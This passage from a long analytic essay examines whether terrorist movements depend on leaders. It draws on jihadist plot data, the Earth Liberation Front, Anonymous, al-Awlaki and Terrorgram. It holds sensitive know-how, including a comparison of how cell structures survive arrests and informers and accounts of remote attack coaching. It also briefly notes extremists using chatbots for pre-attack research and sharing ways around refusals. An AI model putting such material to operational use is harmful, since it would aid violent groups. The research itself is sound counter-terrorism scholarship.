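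### Which claims survived

Hoffman was right that al-Qaeda Central could still direct attacks in the West after losing Afghanistan. It did so in London in 2005, came close over the Atlantic in 2006, and tried again in New York in 2009. In *The Evolution of the Global Terrorist Threat* (2014), a collection of case studies he edited with the Spanish scholar Fernando Reinares, and in his own article of the same year, Hoffman still argued that the movement had leaders. He conceded that al-Qaeda's command over its affiliates and followers had been "uneven", but maintained that bin Laden had never become a mere figurehead.

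Sageman was right that most plots in the West were autonomous, if one counts all of them and judges each by who gave the orders. He was also right that the volunteers nearly always approached al-Qaeda first. His claim that al-Qaeda Central lacked the means to command and control the wider movement holds up quite well for the affiliates and for the many small groups that never reached Pakistan. It fails for the British plots of 2005 and 2006, as his later work acknowledges. His prediction that al-Qaeda was about to disappear was wrong.

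Scholars working from the same papers still disagree about whether al-Qaeda is a single organization or a loose movement, and whether its leaders still guide its affiliates. Gartenstein-Ross and his co-author wrote in 2018 that this debate "remains largely unresolved". Researchers have made more progress on the narrower question of who directed the plots in the West. They now broadly agree about the London bombings and the airliner plot, and their percentages differ mostly because they chose to count different things.

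## Whether attacks without central direction achieve less

Peter Bergen, the journalist who sided with Hoffman in 2008, thought it mattered little how many plots were autonomous. "Leaderless things don't produce big outcomes," he told Sciolino and Schmitt. If he was right, a few directed plots could do more harm than dozens of plots by groups of friends, and Sageman had been counting the wrong thing. Later evidence supports Bergen on the very largest attacks and on jihadist violence worldwide, but much less on Western countries, where people acting alone now carry out nearly all fatal attacks.

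### What an organization adds

Training was probably a large part of Bergen's reasoning, since he later stressed it in Senate testimony. An organization can also pay its attackers' expenses, employ specialists and spend years on a single operation, as al-Qaeda did before 11 September 2001. Lawfare's *The Foreign Policy Essay* emphasizes the division of labour. A group can give each job to someone who is good at it, while a person acting alone has to do everything. In 2003 Dwight Watson drove a tractor to Washington and threatened to set off explosives near the National Mall. He surrendered after two days and turned out to have no weapons.

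People who tried to join the Islamic State and failed provide a rough test of how much an organization matters. *Terrorists Stay Home* identified 25 plots by such people in Europe between January 2014 and June 2019. Nearly all of them had wanted to go to Syria. Only eight plots led to attacks, which killed seven people in total. Abdelhamid Abaaoud, a Belgian who did reach Syria, came back to lead the cell that killed 130 people in Paris in November 2015. The comparison is a little unfair, because people who could not get to Syria may have been less capable to begin with, and the police already knew about anyone they had stopped at an airport.

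### Deaths per attack

Ramon Spaaij, a researcher at Victoria University in Australia, compiled the best-known data on people who attack alone. According to Naked Capitalism's *The "Lone Wolf" Terror Trap* (2015), he found 88 of them in 15 countries between 1968 and 2010. They carried out 198 attacks, or 1.8% of recorded terrorist incidents. War on the Rocks reports that these attacks killed an average of 0.62 people each, compared with 1.6 for all terrorist attacks in the same countries. Lone attacks did not become deadlier over the period, although terrorism in general did.

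One attacker can change averages like these. Spaaij's figures imply about 123 deaths in more than forty years. In July 2011, just after his data end, Anders Behring Breivik killed 77 people in Norway by himself. Including those deaths would raise the average for lone attackers to about 1.0, still well below 1.6.

*Deadlier in the U.S.?* (Phillips, 2015) combined Spaaij's data with records of attacks by groups from 1970 to 2010. Phillips's summary of the results for Good Authority, *Are lone wolves or terrorist groups more deadly?* (2016), reports that the average attack by a group killed almost one person, and the typical lone attack was half as deadly. After Phillips accounted for other possible explanations, groups were still much deadlier in most countries, but lone attackers were usually deadlier in the United States.

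Phillips attributes this to the strength of American counter-terrorism. The authorities monitor phone calls and internet traffic, and the FBI can follow an organization across state lines, while Europe had no police force with similar powers. The American measures hinder a group whose members have to communicate, but do much less to stop someone who tells nobody his plans.

Guns may be another part of the explanation. Phillips found that lone attackers in the United States also killed more people than lone attackers elsewhere, and suggested that easier access to high-capacity weapons might be one reason. Lawfare notes that people acting alone mostly use guns, while organizations mostly use bombs. Easy access to guns would therefore help lone attackers more than groups, and surveillance might not explain all of the American reversal.

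Bergen's rule has some exceptions. In June 2016 a man killed 49 people at a nightclub in Orlando, Florida, apparently without direction from any organization. Two men were responsible for the Oklahoma City bombing, which killed more than three times as many.

Deaths per attack also depend on what the attackers want. A London School of Economics blog post notes that the great majority of terrorist attacks kill nobody, and that some groups deliberately avoid killing. In 2025, for example, left-wing and anarchist terrorists completed 11 attacks in the European Union, mainly against buildings and vehicles, and Europol recorded no victims. A sample with many such groups will make groups in general look less dangerous than an organization trying to kill as many people as it can.

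### The plots that police stop

These comparisons also leave out plots that never became attacks. Police are more likely to discover a group's plot, because its members have to talk to each other and any of them may be an informant. *Comparing Failed, Foiled, Completed and Successful Terrorist Attacks* (2017), by START, a terrorism research consortium at the University of Maryland, examines 121 jihadist plots against the United States between 1993 and 2017. It reports that the authorities wholly or partly foiled 82% of them, mostly through surveillance or an informant who joined the plot early. An informant can only join a plot if the plotters are willing to work with someone else.

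Foiled plots also change the findings for Europe. Norwegian researchers spent nearly two decades compiling the data behind *Introducing the Jihadi Plots in Europe Dataset (JPED)* (2023), and calculated that counting only launched attacks would miss 58.2% of jihadist attack activity in Western Europe. The foiled plots show that networks kept planning large attacks, which the police kept stopping. Launched attacks alone would therefore suggest that jihadists have turned to small attacks by individuals. In *Plots, attacks, and the measurement of terrorism*, Hegghammer and Ketchley call this loss of plots "plot attrition" and warn that it can distort research into the causes of terrorism.

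The Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Terrorism Index 2026* (2026), an annual survey by an Australian think tank, reports that lone attackers in the West were three times more likely to carry out their attack than groups of two or more. A plot's expected harm is the chance that it goes ahead multiplied by the number of people it would then kill, so a group's attack would have to kill three times as many people for the average plot to be equally dangerous. In Phillips's data, group attacks were about twice as deadly as lone ones. In Spaaij's, the average attack of any kind killed about 2.6 times as many people as the average lone attack. On these numbers, the average plot by one person is at least as dangerous as the average plot by a group.

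That is only a rough calculation, because the figures come from different periods and sets of countries. It also assumes today's level of policing. Groups fail more often partly because governments spend so much on catching them, and they would presumably succeed more often if governments stopped. A government may also care more about the worst plot than the average one, and no lone attacker has killed nearly as many people as the hijackers of 11 September 2001.

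People who act alone can also be incompetent. Children and adolescents accounted for 42% of terrorism investigations in Europe and North America in 2025. According to the Institute for Economics & Peace, the authorities foiled 97% of plots involving a minor between 2022 and 2025, compared with 68% of plots involving only adults.

The Institute also compares plots by how many people took part rather than by who directed them. It therefore counts two friends who take orders from nobody as a group, and a man who receives instructions from Syria on his phone as a lone actor.

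### Attackers coached from abroad

Until the middle of 2015, the Islamic State seemed to follow Sageman's model. *Assessing the Islamic State's Commitment to Attacking the West* found that it encouraged sympathizers to attack but did not mount centrally directed operations in Western countries. The article also warned that the group had the resources to do more, and the Paris attacks followed within months.

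*Jihadi Terrorism in Europe* (Nesser, Stenersen and Oftedal, 2016) examined 38 plots in Europe with links to the Islamic State between 2014 and October 2016. In 19 of them, members of the group's networks had reportedly guided the plotters through social media. The researchers also linked 12 of the 38 to the group's international operations section with a high degree of certainty.

Remote guidance was less common in the United States. *The Threat to the United States from the Islamic State's Virtual Entrepreneurs* also covers 38 plots, from March 2014 to March 2017, and found that online coaches had been in contact with the plotters in at least eight (21%), six of them in 2015. The true number may be higher because the coaches preferred encrypted messages, which investigators often cannot read.

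The organization plays a much bigger role in a worldwide count. *Foreign Terrorist Attacks by the Islamic State, 2002-2016* (2017) classified 145 attacks outside the territory the group ruled. It linked 106 of them (73%) directly to the organization and only 22 (15%) to lone individuals inspired by it. The count is a poor guide to the West because it includes countries where the group could send its own people far more easily. It also leaves out foiled plots.

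Emanuel Lutchman's plot in New York State shows how little contact a remotely guided plot required. Lutchman wanted to join the Islamic State in Libya. In December 2015 he found contact details for one of its members, Abu Sa'ad al-Sudani, in a document the group had put online, and wrote to him. Al-Sudani, whom he never met, told him that he would be more useful as an attacker at home and had to prove himself there first. Al-Sudani suggested New Year's Eve, offered advice and moral support, and promised to vouch for Lutchman once he got to Libya. Lutchman planned the attack with three accomplices who were all secretly working for the FBI, and agents arrested him on 30 December. He later pleaded guilty.

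Neither Sageman nor Hoffman had described a plot like this in 2008. Lutchman went looking for the organization, as Sageman would have expected, but he had no "bunch of guys" to radicalize with. The organization had a foreign sanctuary and told him to attack, which fits Hoffman's account, but nobody had trained him there or come to his town to recruit him. Al-Qaeda had also persuaded volunteers who wanted to fight abroad to attack at home instead, but it had needed to get them to Pakistan first, while the Islamic State could persuade them by text message.

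The effect of the coaching is harder to judge. Daveed Gartenstein-Ross, who studies jihadist organizations, told The Irish Times (*Islamic State adds a layer of sophistication in Europe*) that a virtual planner "attempts to fill all the roles that a physical network played". Mueller (2017), in *The Cybercoaching of Terrorists*, replied that the people being coached were mostly incompetent. One accidentally shot himself in the leg, and another set off his bomb too early and killed only himself. Mueller thought the coaches had achieved little beyond the murder of an 85-year-old priest in northern France.

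Mueller was probably too dismissive. *Military Interventions, Jihadi Networks, and Terrorist Entrepreneurs* (Nesser, 2019) describes two more attacks guided online. Rachid Kassim directed the man who killed a policeman and his wife in Magnanville, near Paris, in 2016, and Islamic State members directed the truck attack in Stockholm in April 2017. But most of the coaches' plots did fail. French authorities foiled 17 plots in 2016, and Kassim is thought to have been behind more than half of them.

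None of these attacks killed nearly as many people as the one in Paris in 2015, where several of the attackers had been to Syria and worked as a team. This contrast is the best evidence from the Islamic State's campaign for Bergen's view, because the same organization used both methods in the same countries at about the same time, and the attackers it had trained and sent killed far more people than those it had only coached. But coaching required few resources. A dozen or so English speakers in the Syrian city of Raqqa could contact sympathizers across the United States without sending anyone there.

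Nesser writes that jihadist plots without any contact with a wider network are very rare in Europe, and that the most important people are experienced "entrepreneurs" who recruit and organize others. Djamel Beghal recruited for the Algerian GIA in the 1990s and then built cells for al-Qaeda. While in prison and later on parole, he influenced the men who attacked the magazine *Charlie Hebdo* and a kosher supermarket in Paris in January 2015. A movement whose members were influenced by such a man, but not commanded by him, could still be leaderless by Garfinkel's test. It would still depend on someone with experience and contacts, much as the British volunteers had depended on Rashid Rauf.

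The Islamic State's campaign as a whole was deadlier than any earlier jihadist campaign in Europe. Nesser counts at least 345 deaths from jihadist attacks in Western Europe between 2014 and 2018, compared with at least 267 in the previous twenty years. Attacks peaked at 16 in 2017 and fell to seven in 2018, but jihadists still plotted more attacks in 2018 than in any year before 2015. Some of the foiled plots could have killed many people.

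### Jihadist organization in 2025 and 2026

The share of terrorist attacks in the West that analysts can attribute to a particular group fell from 44% in 2007, the year before the dispute, to under 20% in 2025, according to the Institute for Economics & Peace. These figures cover every ideology, not only jihadism. In 2025 analysts could not connect 40% of attacks to any group or ideology, which may partly reflect a lack of information. Some of those attackers may turn out to have had contacts, as the Madrid bombers did.

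Lone attackers carried out 93% of the fatal terrorist attacks in the West over the last five years. Their share is lower in Europol's figures for the European Union in 2025, at 12 of the 22 completed attacks, but those figures include attacks that killed nobody, and half of the 22 were the left-wing and anarchist attacks on property. Jihadists completed nine attacks, which killed five people and injured 81. Police foiled another 15.

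Terrorists killed 57 people in the West in 2025, nearly four times as many as the year before. On 1 January a man drove a truck into a crowd in New Orleans and killed 14. In December two gunmen killed 15 people at a Hanukkah event on Bondi Beach in Sydney, in the deadliest terrorist attack in Australia's history. Police in both countries initially described the attackers as inspired by the Islamic State. Attacks like these can have political consequences, though seldom the ones the attackers wanted. After Bondi, for example, the Australian government promised tougher laws against hate speech.

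Directed attacks have not stopped. In March 2024, gunmen killed more than 140 people at a concert hall near Moscow. The Islamic State claimed the attack, and American officials attributed it to the group's Afghan branch. It killed more than twice as many people as all terrorists in the West did in 2025. Europol warns that long-standing hierarchical organizations remain active in the European Union. In April 2025, for instance, German police arrested a man who allegedly had trained with Hezbollah in Lebanon the year before and was preparing an attack.

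Outside the West, organizations do most of the killing. The Institute for Economics & Peace counted 5,582 deaths from terrorism worldwide in 2025. The four deadliest organizations, which include the Islamic State and two al-Qaeda affiliates, were responsible for 3,869 of them, or about 70%. About 1% of the deaths were in Western countries. The difference between organizations and lone attackers is larger still when outcomes are measured by political power. Al-Shabaab, now al-Qaeda's strongest affiliate, governs much of southern Somalia, and no collection of lone attackers has come close to governing territory anywhere.

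In *25 Years After 9/11*, a collection of essays from the Soufan Center, a security research organization, Clarke and Broekaert (2026) describe al-Qaeda and the Islamic State as weakened but resilient central organizations. Neither has carried out an attack in the West on the scale of 11 September 2001, and plots they inspire now far outnumber plots they direct. But both movements have grown elsewhere, above all in Africa. Al-Qaeda had about 400 men under arms in 2001. American intelligence now estimates that it has 15,000 to 28,000 worldwide, and that the Islamic State and its affiliates have 12,000 to 18,000.

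The essays differ on what keeps these movements strong. In the preface, Ali Soufan, a former FBI agent, attributes their power to a simple story about a Western war on Islam, not to leadership, money or territory. This is very close to Amoss's "leading ideas". A story may be enough to inspire one man to attack with a truck, but an army of several thousand has to be paid. The book also describes the Islamic State's al-Karrar office in Somalia, which funds affiliates across Africa and helped to finance the 2021 bombing at Kabul airport. The Somali branch has only a few hundred fighters and has never attacked the United States, but it is an important hub because it sends money to other branches.

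Most of the affiliates are fighting local wars, and the US counter-terrorism strategy of May 2026 lists drug cartels and criminal gangs ahead of jihadist groups. Clarke and Broekaert think this shift in priorities is premature. Brian Michael Jenkins, another contributor, describes the affiliates as adaptable and highly opportunistic, and Amira Jadoon argues that a group's turn to local causes "is reversible". Al-Qaeda is a precedent. The US national security strategy of 1997 did not mention the group, which bombed two American embassies the next year.

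### Chatbots and the work of an organization

Bergen argued in part that people acting alone lack expert help, and AI chatbots could in principle provide some of it. Europol reports that in 2025 terrorists and violent extremists used AI applications for preliminary research before attacks. They also used chatbots to recruit people and spread propaganda, and image, audio and video generators to produce more propaganda. Most of this AI-generated material was hateful but legal, because developers train most of these tools to refuse illegal requests. Some users have found and shared ways around these restrictions.

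Preliminary research is only a small part of what organizations have done for attackers. Of the three things a leader may supply, a chatbot can offer something like inspiration and one kind of resource, information. It cannot send money, as al-Sudani did for one American, or provide a training camp. Lutchman was hoping for a recommendation to an organization he wanted to join, which a chatbot could not have given him either.

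These limits matter less to someone who already intends to attack and does not want any organization's approval. Europol thinks wider access to modern technology is making sophisticated attacks easier even for lone actors and small cells. If so, the gap in deaths that Spaaij and Phillips found in pre-2011 data may narrow. But most attacks in the European Union in 2025 were still simple, and lone attackers used a knife or other blade in nine of the 12 attacks they completed.

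## What happened when coordinators of leaderless movements were removed

Some prominent people in apparently leaderless movements turned out to matter a great deal when governments arrested or killed them, although in theory a movement without a commander should suffer little from such losses. Terrorgram, a neo-Nazi network, largely fell apart after its leading figures went to jail. The hacker movement Anonymous survived the arrest of Hector Monsegur, although his own small crew did not. The preacher Anwar al-Awlaki kept finding new listeners after an American drone killed him. Radical environmentalists had already become less active by the time the FBI caught the group behind their most expensive attacks, so the arrests account for less of the decline than they seem to.

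### Ten people and one arrest

Suppose a movement has ten members. In a star network, one person in the middle knows the other nine, who know nobody else. If the police arrest the person in the middle, the other nine are isolated. A random arrest has only a one in ten chance of catching that person, and otherwise the remaining members can still reach one another through the centre. In a ring, each member knows two neighbours, and any single arrest leaves the other nine connected in a line. A second arrest would usually cut the line in two. If the members form five separate pairs that don't coordinate with one another, an arrest harms only one pair.

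Ronfeldt and Arquilla (2001), in *Networks, Netwars, and the Fight for the Future*, thought that the information revolution favoured "all-channel" networks, in which every member is connected to every other. Arresting one member of such a network leaves the rest connected, but any member who becomes an informer can name all the others.

One way to compare these networks is to count the pairs of people who can get a message to each other, directly or through other members. A network of ten people has 45 possible pairs.

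| Network | Pairs in contact before any arrest | After the most damaging arrest | After a random arrest, on average | Most people one informer can name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 45 | 0 | 32.4 | 9 |
| Ring | 45 | 36 | 36 | 2 |
| All-channel | 45 | 36 | 36 | 9 |
| Five separate pairs | 5 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

The average for the star is 32.4 because nine arrests in ten leave 36 pairs in contact and one in ten leaves none.

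An arrest removes only one connection from the five separate pairs, but they had few to begin with, and a ring still has nine times as many after an arrest. Beam nevertheless preferred something like the separate pairs because he mainly feared informers, and an informer in a pair can name only one other person. To make up for the 40 missing connections, he relied on his premise that like-minded people will act alike without contact.

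If there is also an eleventh person, a publisher whom all ten members read but none contacts, arresting the publisher changes none of the numbers in the table, because the members never used the publisher to reach each other. The arrest does stop new guidance, so nobody will tell the members what to make of the next war or election, or praise the latest attack. But they still have the old texts and can follow them for as long as the texts seem relevant.

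Outsiders can find it hard to tell a publisher from the centre of a star network, since both are well known and have followers, but only the centre's followers write back. Similar uncertainty can arise in networks unrelated to violence, as in the dispute over who controls the AI network Bittensor.

### Random arrests and targeted ones

Large networks are seldom as regular as a star or a ring. *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, a 2000 paper by the physicists Albert, Jeong and Barabási, compared two kinds of simulated network, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. In one kind, the links ran between nodes chosen at random, so most nodes had about four. The other kind, called a scale-free network, grew one node at a time, and a node with twice as many links as another was twice as likely to gain a link from each new node. This produces many nodes with few links and a few hubs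 with very many.

The physicists then removed nodes and measured the average number of steps on the shortest route between any two that remained. When they removed 5% of a scale-free network at random, the average did not change, because most of the nodes they removed had few links. When they removed the 5% with the most links, the average doubled. Once they had removed about 18% of the nodes, starting with the most linked, the network broke into many small pieces. The random network had no real hubs, so it made little difference how they chose the nodes, and it fell apart at about 28% either way.

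A map of the internet from the same period gave a more extreme result. Removing 2.5% of its nodes at random had no effect, but removing the 2.5% with the most links more than tripled the average distance.

This helps explain why a movement can seem indestructible for years and then collapse. When police arrest whoever makes a mistake, they remove members more or less at random, and if the movement has hubs, they usually miss them. Once they have worked out who the hubs are, they can do far more damage with a handful of arrests.

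The nodes in the simulation cannot react, but a real movement may find a new hub, which is why Sparrow wanted targets to be difficult to replace as well as central. Arresting the person at the centre of a ten-person star delays the movement by at most a week if one of the other nine can take over in that time, but nobody can take over if only the arrested person knew who the others were. The simulation also measures only whether nodes can reach one another, and Beam's cells were supposed to operate without contact with one another.

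Few militants have kept themselves that isolated, even when they recommended it to others. Alex Curtis, a white separatist in San Diego, wanted his movement to have a public propaganda arm and a separate tier of lone attackers. According to Gruen, he then tried to fill both roles. He published a periodical and ran a telephone hotline while he and four associates vandalized synagogues and harassed local politicians. One informant, who had a criminal case pending, gave investigators evidence, and another befriended a member of the cell. Curtis pleaded guilty after his indictment in November 2000. His plea deal also cut his connections to the movement by barring him from contact with 138 known extremists during his sentence.

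### The Earth Liberation Front and Operation Backfire

The Earth Liberation Front should have been among the hardest movements to disrupt by removing leaders, because its arsonists seemed to have no contact with each other. In the early 2000s, the FBI estimated that it and the related Animal Liberation Front had committed some 600 criminal acts in the United States since 1996, causing more than $42 million in damage. A 1998 fire at a ski resort in Vail, Colorado, accounted for $12 million of this.

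The FBI merged seven investigations into Operation Backfire in 2004, according to *Operation Backfire* (MacClellan, 2023). The operation targeted one group, known as the Family. The FBI made the first arrests in December 2005, and prosecutors eventually indicted seventeen people. *Countering Ecoterrorism in the United States* (Deshpande and Ernst, 2012) puts the damage the group did between 1996 and 2001 at more than $40 million.

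If these figures are right, fewer than twenty people did nearly all the damage that the FBI attributed to two national movements. The comparison is rough because the estimates come from different times. MacClellan puts the damage in the case at about $48 million, which is more than the FBI's earlier total for both movements. Even so, it seems clear that a few people working together committed the most destructive attacks, while many of the 600 acts must have done very little damage.

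The members of the Family were vulnerable because they knew each other. One of them, Jacob Ferguson, agreed to help the FBI and secretly recorded conversations with his old comrades. If the movement had consisted only of unconnected cells, he would have had hardly anyone to record. The wider movement may well have been leaderless, but it contained an organization that outsiders had not noticed.

It is much less clear that the arrests caused the movement's decline. Pacific Standard's *Whatever Happened to 'Eco-Terrorism'?* describes a Canadian working paper that counted "eco-terrorist" attacks in the United States and other countries. Attacks rose sharply in 1999, peaked at 163 in 2001, fell after 2003, and had almost stopped by 2012. The decline began about two years before the first Backfire arrests. The Family had stopped its attacks in 2001, before the FBI caught it.

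According to EBSCO's reference article *Ecoterrorism and radical environmentalists*, experts mostly attribute the decline to governments paying more attention to terrorism after 11 September 2001. Investigators gained new powers under the PATRIOT Act and more resources than was usual for this kind of crime. The Intercept (2019) reports that eco-terrorism became the Justice Department's main domestic terrorism concern, and a retired FBI agent who had worked on Backfire credited its success to money and support from management. Some activists may also have concluded that arson would win them no sympathy so soon after a major terrorist attack.

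Backfire might still explain why the attacks did not increase again. Anyone thinking of joining the movement after 2006 knew that the FBI could solve an arson case years later and that old friends might testify. Garfinkel had feared that harsh sentences might instead win recruits. He quoted a leftist magazine's complaint that a young activist in Oregon had received more than 22 years for burning three vehicles, while a drunk driver who killed a woman received ten. If Backfire did create sympathizers, very few of them committed arson.

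The Earth Liberation Front's name survived, as the doctrine predicts. Somebody burned a backhoe in Guadalajara, Mexico, in March 2009, and the Front claimed the attack. Garfinkel had pointed out that such a movement could have no members for a time and then revive when one or two people discovered its writings. But by 2012 hardly anyone was acting on the Front's writings, at least under that name. People outside the movement seem to have taken up its ideas. The Combating Terrorism Center's *From Earth Liberation to Accelerationism*, which reviews fifty years of attacks on American infrastructure, finds that sabotage tactics have spread between the far left and the far right.

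### Anonymous after Hector Monsegur

Anonymous had no membership, and anyone could use its name. Wong and Brown (2013), in *E-Bandits in Global Activism*, treat it as a sign that activism "has outgrown organizations as the way by which individuals connect". In December 2010, people using the name disrupted the websites of PayPal and other payment companies that had cut off WikiLeaks, which publishes leaked documents. In July 2011, American authorities charged fourteen people over the attack on PayPal. Most were ordinary participants, so their arrests resembled the random removals in the simulation, and Anonymous continued.

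Monsegur, known as Sabu, was much more prominent. He was a leading member of LulzSec, an Anonymous offshoot of about half a dozen hackers that broke into several company and government systems in spring 2011. The FBI arrested him at his home in New York on 7 June, and he agreed to cooperate almost immediately. On 25 June, LulzSec announced that it was disbanding, after fifty days.

But the FBI left him in the movement, where he continued posting as Sabu while reporting on the people he talked to. On 6 March 2012 prosecutors revealed his role and announced charges against five other men. They later credited him with helping to prevent at least 300 attacks. The simulation leaves out this alternative to decapitation. A hub who secretly works for the police can tell them who else is in the network, and the network has no reason to look for a replacement.

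Anonymous remained active while Monsegur was an informant, but its operations in that period are poor evidence that the movement could do without its hubs. In December 2011 hackers broke into Stratfor, a private intelligence company, and in February 2012 Anonymous released a recording of a conference call in which the FBI and British police discussed how to catch hackers. Prosecutors attributed both operations to men in Monsegur's circle, and he was still part of that circle at the time.

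The months after March 2012 are a better test, because by then the public knew about Monsegur and the men around him faced charges. Wong and Brown cite news reports of Anonymous taking up several new causes late that year. It retaliated against Israel over a threat to Gaza's internet access, attacked the Westboro Baptist Church for planning to picket after the Sandy Hook school shooting, and pursued a rape case involving an Ohio school football team. One article from the end of December called 2012 "The Hackers' Big Year".

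People did not need Monsegur to keep using the Anonymous name, but LulzSec depended on him and a few others. Their skills were hard to replace because breaking into a security company takes more expertise than publicizing a grievance or overloading a website.

Anonymous attracted much less attention later in the decade. Learning that Sabu had been an informant may have made people reluctant to trust each other, and one of the Stratfor hackers received ten years in prison. But the quietest period came several years after the arrests, and by then websites were better protected and many activists had moved on to other things. In February 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, people using the name Anonymous declared a "cyber war" on the Russian government. They didn't need anyone's permission to revive the name, and nobody could show that they were the same people as before.

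### Anwar al-Awlaki's recordings

Anwar al-Awlaki was an American-born preacher whose English lectures on Islamic history were popular long before he openly supported terrorism. He moved to Yemen and joined al-Qaeda's affiliate there. On 30 September 2011 an American drone killed him and Samir Khan, the editor of the affiliate's English-language magazine.

Before his death, Anwar al-Awlaki commanded one attacker, exchanged emails with another, and reached a third only through his published lectures. Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, who tried to destroy an airliner over Detroit in December 2009, told the FBI that al-Awlaki had approved the plot and told him to carry it out over the United States. Nidal Hasan, an army psychiatrist who killed thirteen people at Fort Hood in Texas in November 2009, had sent al-Awlaki a series of emails and received two replies, neither of which told him to attack.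 Roshonara Choudhry, a student who stabbed a British member of parliament in 2010, had listened to many hours of al-Awlaki's lectures but never contacted him.

The drone strike ended the first kind of relationship, but the Yemeni affiliate could still direct plots. In 2012 it tried again to bomb a flight to the United States, and failed because the man it chose was an informant. This is not surprising, because al-Awlaki had never led the affiliate. Documents from bin Laden's house show that its leader had proposed al-Awlaki for the job, but bin Laden was not persuaded. Other editors took over Khan's magazine and kept publishing it for several years.

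Attackers kept using al-Awlaki's recordings. The brothers who bombed the Boston Marathon in 2013 had his material, and one of the couple who killed fourteen people in San Bernardino, California, in 2015 had listened to his lectures. Al-Qaeda never found another English-speaking preacher with as large a following. He was an excellent target by Sparrow's rule because he was central and hard to replace, but his followers did not need a replacement because they could still listen to his recordings.

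The number of attacks the recordings caused is harder to establish. An English speaker who already wants to fight will probably search for lectures on jihad and come across al-Awlaki, so his name can turn up in a case even if his recordings didn't cause the attack. Sunstein's objection to Sageman applies here too, because investigators examine the computers of people who attacked, and nobody knows how many listeners did nothing. The Islamic State's rise in 2014 would have produced more attackers in any case, including some who listened to him. His death may have added to his appeal by making him a martyr.

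YouTube was a hub for Anwar al-Awlaki's recorded lectures, and many people found them there. In 2017, six years after the American government killed him, the company made the first serious attempt to remove them. It took down most of the recordings, including early lectures that did not mention violence. Copies survived on other sites, but people were less likely to come across them by accident.

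### How Terrorgram grew a centre

Terrorgram was a network of neo-Nazi accounts on the messaging service Telegram. Its members believed in militant accelerationism, the idea that terrorist attacks can hasten society's collapse and clear the way for all-white states. ProPublica and the documentary series FRONTLINE traced the network to a Slovak student, Pavol Beňadik, and allegedly a Canadian, Matthew Althorpe. In the summer of 2019 they began circulating a list of seven allied accounts. A German research centre later tracked about 400 channels and 200 group chats. The reporters linked 35 crimes to the network, including shootings, stabbings and bomb plots.

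At first, removing parts of the movement achieved very little. Althorpe's main channel was central but easy to replace. When Telegram deleted it, he opened another with almost the same name and, by his own account, had 1,000 followers within seven hours.

In early 2021 Telegram banned dozens of channels at once. *Dismantling digital terror* (2025), a study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, reports that the organizers responded by forming a small group called the Terrorgram Collective. They stopped trying to maintain hundreds of linked channels and concentrated on longer publications that celebrated earlier killers as "saints". The bans turned a loose network into something closer to an organization, with a centre the police could attack, whereas Beam had expected pressure to break organizations up into cells.

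Slovak police arrested Beňadik in May 2022. American prosecutors say two Americans, Dallas Humber and Matthew Allison, led the Collective from that July. ISD considers them skilled propagandists who lacked their predecessors' ability to organize, and reports that the network lost momentum. Yet its two deadliest known attacks came after Beňadik's arrest. In October 2022 Juraj Krajčík killed two people outside an LGBTQ+ bar in Bratislava, and in November a teenager killed four at two schools in Aracruz, Brazil.

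ProPublica found that Beňadik had mentored Krajčík since Krajčík was sixteen, and that Humber and Allison had also urged him to act. After Beňadik was arrested, Krajčík still had two other mentors. The quality of a network's publications is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous it is, because a few private conversations with a willing teenager can matter more.

### Whether Terrorgram had leaders

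The ADL describes Terrorgram as a decentralized network. Lawyers for Allison, who pleaded not guilty, described the chats as "a chaotic mix of hyperbole and posts without any recognized leader". But American prosecutors called Humber a leader of the Collective, and she pleaded guilty to charges that included conspiracy and soliciting the murder of federal officials.

Both descriptions are partly right. Thousands of people read the channels, and most probably never spoke to anyone in the Collective, which had about eight known members. For these readers, the Collective was a publisher. But its members also talked privately with some of the attackers. According to court records that ProPublica cites, Humber told Allison shortly after the Bratislava attack that she was in contact with someone who was planning a racist school shooting. Unlike a mere publisher, Humber knew about that attack weeks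 beforehand.

She lacked an ordinary commander's authority. Prosecutors say she promised to narrate Krajčík's manifesto as an audiobook if he became a "saint", so she offered him fame but could not punish him if he refused. A Slovak prosecutor believed that Beňadik had never met his fellow organizers and did not know their real names. These contacts resemble the Islamic State's remotely guided plots more than leaderless resistance, although the network as a whole had fewer rules than the Islamic State and no territory or money to offer.

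### After the arrests of 2024

American police arrested Humber and Allison in September 2024. ISD found that posts from neo-Nazi accelerationist accounts fell by nearly 72% between August and November, and concluded that the Collective had depended heavily on a few charismatic people. It contrasted the Collective with the Islamic State, which recovered better from losing leaders because it was more formally organized. If ISD is right, removing key people can disrupt a network with little structure more easily than a hierarchy, because the network has no procedure for replacing them.

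But Telegram, another hub, came under pressure during the same months. French authorities arrested its chief executive, Pavel Durov, in August 2024, and the company then promised to police illegal content and to give the authorities the phone numbers and internet addresses of suspected criminals. ProPublica reports that white supremacists began to flee the service in response. They might have done so even if Humber and Allison had remained free, and a count from August to November cannot be used to separate the two causes. Some of the decline may also reflect users moving to other platforms. Many extremists gathered on X, although the reporters could not find the Collective's terrorism manuals there.

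The US State Department designated the Collective as a terrorist group on 13 January 2025, along with leaders in Brazil, Croatia and South Africa, but this came too late to explain the fall. Clarke, Carmichael and Hughes (2025), in *Why the Terrorgram Collective Designation Matters*, point out that, unlike earlier white supremacist groups on the list, the Collective had adherents in the United States. Designation may help prevent a revival by making it riskier to host the material or send money, but it is difficult to enforce against ordinary readers because nobody formally joins Terrorgram. Several white supremacist channels still on Telegram commented on the news, according to Counter Extremism Project's *Extremist Content Online*.

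People kept reading the old texts. Two teenagers who carried out school shootings in the United States, in December 2024 and January 2025, left manifestos that mentioned Terrorgram publications or attackers. ISD cautions that their motives were more mixed than those of earlier white supremacist attackers, and that it is unclear whether they wanted lasting political change. Like al-Awlaki's listeners, they might have found inspiration elsewhere if the Terrorgram material had disappeared.

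In December 2025 prosecutors said that Humber had continued to coordinate with members of the group and other attackers from a county jail, through letters, phone calls and video calls. Raw Story's *‘Ruthless neo-Nazi terrorist’ grooms new attackers from inside jail* (2025) reports that they urged the judge to accept her plea agreement partly so that she could go to a federal prison with stricter rules. She received a 30-year sentence on 17 December, according to the Justice Department's *Leader of Transnational Terrorist Group Sentenced to 30 Years in Prison*.

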